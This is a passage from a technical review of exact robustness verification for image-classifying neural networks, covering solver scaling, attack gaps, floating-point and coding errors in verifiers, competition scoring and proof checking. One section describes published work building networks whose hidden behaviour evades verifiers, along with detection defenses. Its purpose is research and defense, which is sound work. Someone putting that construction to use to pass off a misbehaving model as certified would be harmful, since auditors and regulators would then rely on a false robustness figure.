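Faster solvers will extend the range, but it is hard to predict how far. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite evidence that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Real search times grow much more slowly than they would if each additional unstable ReLU doubled the work, in which case even a millionfold speedup would allow only 20 more. In Tjeng and colleagues' pair of networks with identical architectures, the one with 425 more unstable ReLUs took 39 times as long on average, or about five doublings, although the time limit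 held down its mean.

The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique had cut running time by more than half on some control problems. Another tool, NNV, has a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its results can't replace exact distances for evaluating an attack.

Vidal and Ferry also give a practical reason to prefer verifiable networks. Many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on a task, so a developer can choose one with other desirable properties. This makes sense for someone who needs a network with a proof, but the more deliberately developers choose networks for verifiability, the less we can infer from those networks about the ones they rejected.

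### Findings that may hold on larger networks

Marro and Lombardi's results show no steady relationship between attack error and network size that would let researchers extrapolate from small networks. With adversarial training, the pool's overshoot rose with the number of ReLUs on both datasets, from 2.5% to 8.8% on MNIST and from 3.1% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10. With stability training, it rose on MNIST but fell from 2.4% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10. The comparison covers only three architectures per dataset, and they differ in more than size.

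The finding most likely to carry over to larger networks is that PGD misses images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside the radius. Such examples are hard to reach from a random start, and this explanation doesn't depend on the network being small. How many images PGD would miss on larger networks is much less certain.

The benefit of adversarial training probably carries over to large networks too, since the results of attacks on them also support it. The tendency of linear certificates to become looser with depth and width probably carries over as well. Salman and colleagues saw it across networks of several sizes, though they measured the looseness only relative to PGD.

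The usual attacks did so badly on Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network that we have much less reason to expect a pool of attacks to stay within a few percent of the exact distance.

It isn't clear whether favoring nearly linear networks makes attacks look better or worse. Gradients should be more reliable on such networks, but PGD missed 43% of the breakable images on a network where more than 96% of the ReLUs were stable.

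### A design that would test this

A better study would choose its networks before running a verifier. It could start from one ordinary architecture and double the width several times at constant depth, then vary the depth separately. It would train networks of each size with normal, adversarial and certified training, using several random seeds. It would test all the networks on the same random sample of test images, with the same attacks and time limit, and report the results for every network, including any on which the verifier settled almost no images.

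For each network, let v be the number of images on which the attack fails but the verifier finds an adversarial example. Let u be the number on which the attack fails and the verifier reaches no decision. With N images, the attack gap lies between v/N and (v + u)/N. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 images.

| ReLUs | v | u | Attack gap | Gap if undecided images are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
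| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 4,000 | 35 | 10 | 3.5 to 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 16,000 | 40 | 150 | 4.0 to 19.0 points | 4.7 points |

On these images, the gap certainly grows between the first two sizes. The last interval is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a more than fourfold rise. Dropping the undecided images would hide this uncertainty and suggest that the gap keeps growing slowly.

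The researchers could narrow that interval by picking 30 of the 150 undecided images at random and giving the verifier much more time on each. If it settled all 30 and found adversarial examples for 6, they could estimate that about 30 of the 150 have adversarial examples. The estimated gap would then be 7 points, with a sampling margin of about 2 points. Choosing the 30 images that look easiest would reintroduce the selection bias that the study was meant to avoid.

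## Errors in the verifiers themselves

An exact result is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. A verifier models the network as computing with real numbers, but both the network and the verifier run on computers that round most results. Verifiers are also large programs that can contain bugs. Either problem can lead to a false proof, in which the verifier reports that an image is robust although an adversarial example exists within the radius. Either can also lead to a false counterexample, which the network classifies correctly.

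### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format common in neural networks keeps about 7 decimal digits, and the 64-bit format keeps about 16. The table shows the same three numbers added in two orders, with rounding after each step.

| Order of addition | 32-bit result | 64-bit result | Exact result |
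|---|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. The same error occurs in the 64-bit format with larger numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right and to 2020 when it cancels the two 10²⁰ terms first.

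A network's scores are long sums of moderately sized terms, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. But software libraries add the terms in different orders on different processors, so the same network can have slightly different margins on two machines. If the margin is close enough to zero, the two machines can give different answers.

The verifier has rounding errors of its own, and mixed-integer solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. The verifier's result can therefore be wrong about the network as computed in exact real arithmetic. Even a result that is right about that network may not hold for the deployed program, which can compute different outputs. Higher precision in the verifier helps with its own errors but doesn't change what the deployed program computes.

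### False proofs on ordinary trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false robustness proofs by MIPVerify. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training and a loss term that encourages stable ReLUs. For each network, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened them until it could only just prove robustness. They then searched for adversarial examples within the verified radius, using five implementations of the convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

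The implementation's output contradicted the verifier's result in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. This happened with every implementation at least once on each dataset. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image to bring its worst-case margin (the smallest margin in the ball) as close to zero as they could. The largest margin their final search overcame was 0.00032. Few unmodified test images are likely to have a worst-case margin that small, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false.

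They also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions. CROWN's looser bounds happened to leave a safety margin on these images, whereas a complete verifier is designed to decide every case right up to the boundary.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Someone who controls the network's weights can make rounding errors matter much more. Zombori and colleagues modified a convolutional MNIST network whose exact robust error Tjeng and colleagues had measured as 4.38%. In the modified network, every image can be changed slightly, within the allowed radius, to alter the answer, so the true robust error is 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

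On a set of simpler deceptive networks, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer at every setting tested, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. When solvers round in similar ways, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defense: adding a tiny amount of random noise to every weight and verifying the network again. The noise disables the hidden behaviour about half the time. In three trials where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it on 76% to 98% of the test images. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible, so passing this test doesn't prove that a network has no hidden behaviour.

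Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the arithmetic used to run them. Some of their modified MNIST networks had an accuracy of 98.11% at one floating-point precision and 0.11% at the other. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such attacks. Even a verifier with provably correct bounds can miss this change in behaviour, because its bounds apply to the network in real-number arithmetic and the change occurs only in the deployed program.

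These results matter most when the person using the verifier did not train the network, for example when a regulator certifies a company's product. In that case, a robust-accuracy figure could be wrong by any amount. Researchers who train their own networks have little reason to expect behaviour like this.

### Tests with planted counterexamples

When a verifier proves robustness and no attack succeeds, there is usually no independent way to check the proof. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 inputs whose planted adversarial examples had escaped both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. A verifier that certifies any of these inputs as robust is wrong, because each has a known adversarial example.

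The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages, with the number of planted examples in brackets. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth alternatives to the ReLU, and vision transformers are a newer type of image classifier.

| Verifier | Plain ReLU networks (137) | ReLU networks with average pooling (20) | Tanh and sigmoid networks (29) | Vision transformers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
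| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not supported |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not supported |

The errors with average pooling came from a coding mistake, not from rounding. Average pooling slides a window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The code assumed that the window moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by any other distance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both take their bounds from the library that contained this mistake, so comparing their results would often have failed to reveal a false proof. The library's developers have since fixed the mistake. The cause of Marabou's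 errors is unknown, though its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi.

The verifiers gave no false proofs on plain ReLU networks, which is reassuring because most of the exact results in this field come from such networks. But they may have had few chances to make a mistake, since these networks were hard to verify and a verifier that runs out of time can't give a false proof. Even on inputs with no planted example, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in fewer than half of the cases on each of the plain convolutional designs.

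### Conflicting verdicts in competitions

The annual verification competition runs many tools on the same queries, so disagreements between tools reveal some errors. These disagreements have been hard to settle. In 2021, tools did not have to supply the counterexamples they claimed to have found. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the organisers considered taking a vote among the tools, or counting a result as wrong if only one tool gave it, but acknowledged that the tool in the minority could be right.

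*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a query for which α,β-CROWN correctly reported that a counterexample existed but was penalized because its team supplied the counterexample only after the competition.

Even when a verifier supplies a counterexample, whether its answer is judged correct can depend on the numerical tolerance used in the check. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under more than one tolerance. Under the smaller tolerance, the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples appears to have risen from 55 to 437 for the tool SobolBox and from 2 to 20 for CORA. Some counterexamples also worked on one type of hardware but failed on another.

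*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for checking counterexamples. The organisers ran every counterexample through the network in a fixed version of the software. The input had to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the organisers could not use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Earlier rules had applied a tolerance to the query itself, so two opposite verdicts could in principle both count as correct.

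| Tool | Queries settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The other three tools gave no wrong answers. The last column doesn't show how many of the errors were false proofs. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received no credit for any counterexample, so most of its 955 errors are probably missing or invalid counterexamples.

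The counts can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually discover one only when another tool finds a counterexample. One set of 100 queries avoids this problem because its networks encode logical formulas, half of them known to be solvable and the rest known to be unsolvable. The organisers are considering using such known answers to score tools directly.

### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

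A verifier's counterexample is much easier to check than a verdict of robustness, because running the deployed network on it once is enough. That run includes all the rounding the deployed program does. The result applies only to the software and hardware used, so a network that runs on several devices needs to be checked on each.

A claim of robustness covers every image in the ball, so checking it requires a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a verifier based on linear programming can record one. The proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier's search fixed a ReLU as on or off. Each leaf has a list of numbers showing that the linear constraints there contradict one another.

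The one-input network used earlier gives a simple example. Its margin is 4 − 2x when x is at least 1. Suppose the verifier claims robustness at radius 1.5. In the branch with x ≥ 1, an error would have to satisfy two constraints:

- x ≤ 1.5, because the input must lie within the radius
- 4 ≤ 2x, because the margin must be zero or negative

Multiplying the first constraint by 2 gives 2x ≤ 3. Adding the second constraint gives 4 ≤ 3, which is false, so the branch contains no error. The certificate for this leaf is the two multipliers, 2 and 1. A solver may take a long time to find suitable multipliers for a real network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

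A checker can therefore be a short program even if the verifier is long. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that proving a whole mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, and describes a checker that its developers did prove correct. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors of its own. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, which a checker can test without rounding or trusting the solver.

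The main drawback of proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of branches, which can be exponential in the number of units, and that storing it may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Few verifiers produce proofs, and the competition's organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. A correct proof also applies only to the network as computed with real numbers, so it can't rule out an error caused by rounding in the deployed program.

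The upper end of a robust-accuracy interval is more trustworthy than the lower end, which depends on proofs that most studies don't check independently. Attacking the images declared robust partly tests these proofs, because a single successful attack shows that a proof is wrong.

### Verifying the arithmetic that the network uses

Outward rounding protects a verifier against its own rounding errors. Whenever the verifier computes a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value stays inside. With three decimal places, for example, it would store one third as the range from 0.333 to 0.334.

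To cover the deployed program as well, the verifier must widen each range by the largest rounding error that the program could make. For a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ added in any order, that error is at most about

n × u × Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. With 784 pixels and products whose absolute values sum to 10, the limit is about 0.0005. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because many of the individual rounding errors cancel.

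The wider ranges leave some images near the boundary undecided. The guarantee also depends on how the deployed program does its calculations. The formula above doesn't cover Winograd convolution, for example, because that method rearranges the multiplications. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of such verifiers state which implementations their guarantees cover.

They consider outward rounding more practical than solving the mixed-integer program with exact fractions. Exact solvers are likely to be slow, and the verifier would also have to compute all its bounds exactly. Even then, the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they know of provides.

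Quantized networks avoid floating-point rounding errors by restricting weights and activations to a limited set of values, such as small whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the computer's number format, so a verifier can reproduce the deployed calculation bit for bit. Binarized networks are the extreme case, and Jia and Rinard's earlier exact counts for them don't depend on floating-point rounding.

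Quantizing a network usually lowers its accuracy or robustness, as in the earlier comparison of binarized and ReLU networks. Exact results for the quantized copy also may not apply to the original.

A shortcut that takes less computation is to verify at a slightly larger radius than the one reported, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee that the claim is correct, because a verifier's error can be much larger than the difference between the radii. It is still a useful check on an ordinary network, since a noticeable change in robust accuracy between two such close radii needs investigation.

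### The likely error in a robust-accuracy figure

Rounding can change the verdict on an image only if its worst-case margin is very close to zero. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test images have worst-case margins spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and rounding can shift a margin by up to 0.0003. Rounding can then change the verdict only for margins between −0.0003 and 0.0003, and on average fewer than one image would fall in that range.

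Zombori and colleagues provide some direct evidence from the unmodified MNIST network with a robust error of 4.38%. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a million, more than ten times the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, and MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same on every test image. When they changed the weights by up to one part in a thousand, the robust error was 4.37%, a net difference of one image in 10,000.

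Rounding probably changes the robust accuracy of an ordinary trained network by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point. That is much less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points for this network, or the several points that timeouts often leave open. But the direct evidence comes from a single network with certified training. The effect could be larger on a network with very large weights, or one where many images have their nearest adversarial example almost exactly at the test radius. For minimal distortions, the rounding error is usually well below the tolerance of the bisection.

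Coding mistakes can have a much larger effect, because one mistake in the code for a type of layer can affect every image on networks that use it. The competition gives only a rough idea of how common such errors are, because its queries are not a random sample. α,β-CROWN's single error in 2026 would correspond to about 3 images in 10,000, or 0.03 percentage points. NeuralSAT's 94 errors would correspond to about 3.4 points, though some of them may have been missing counterexamples.

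Before using a verifier to count the robust images in a large set, it makes sense to test it on planted counterexamples in networks with the same types of layer as the network being measured. Researchers can also recheck a random sample of the images declared robust with a second verifier, preferably one that doesn't share the first verifier's code for computing bounds.
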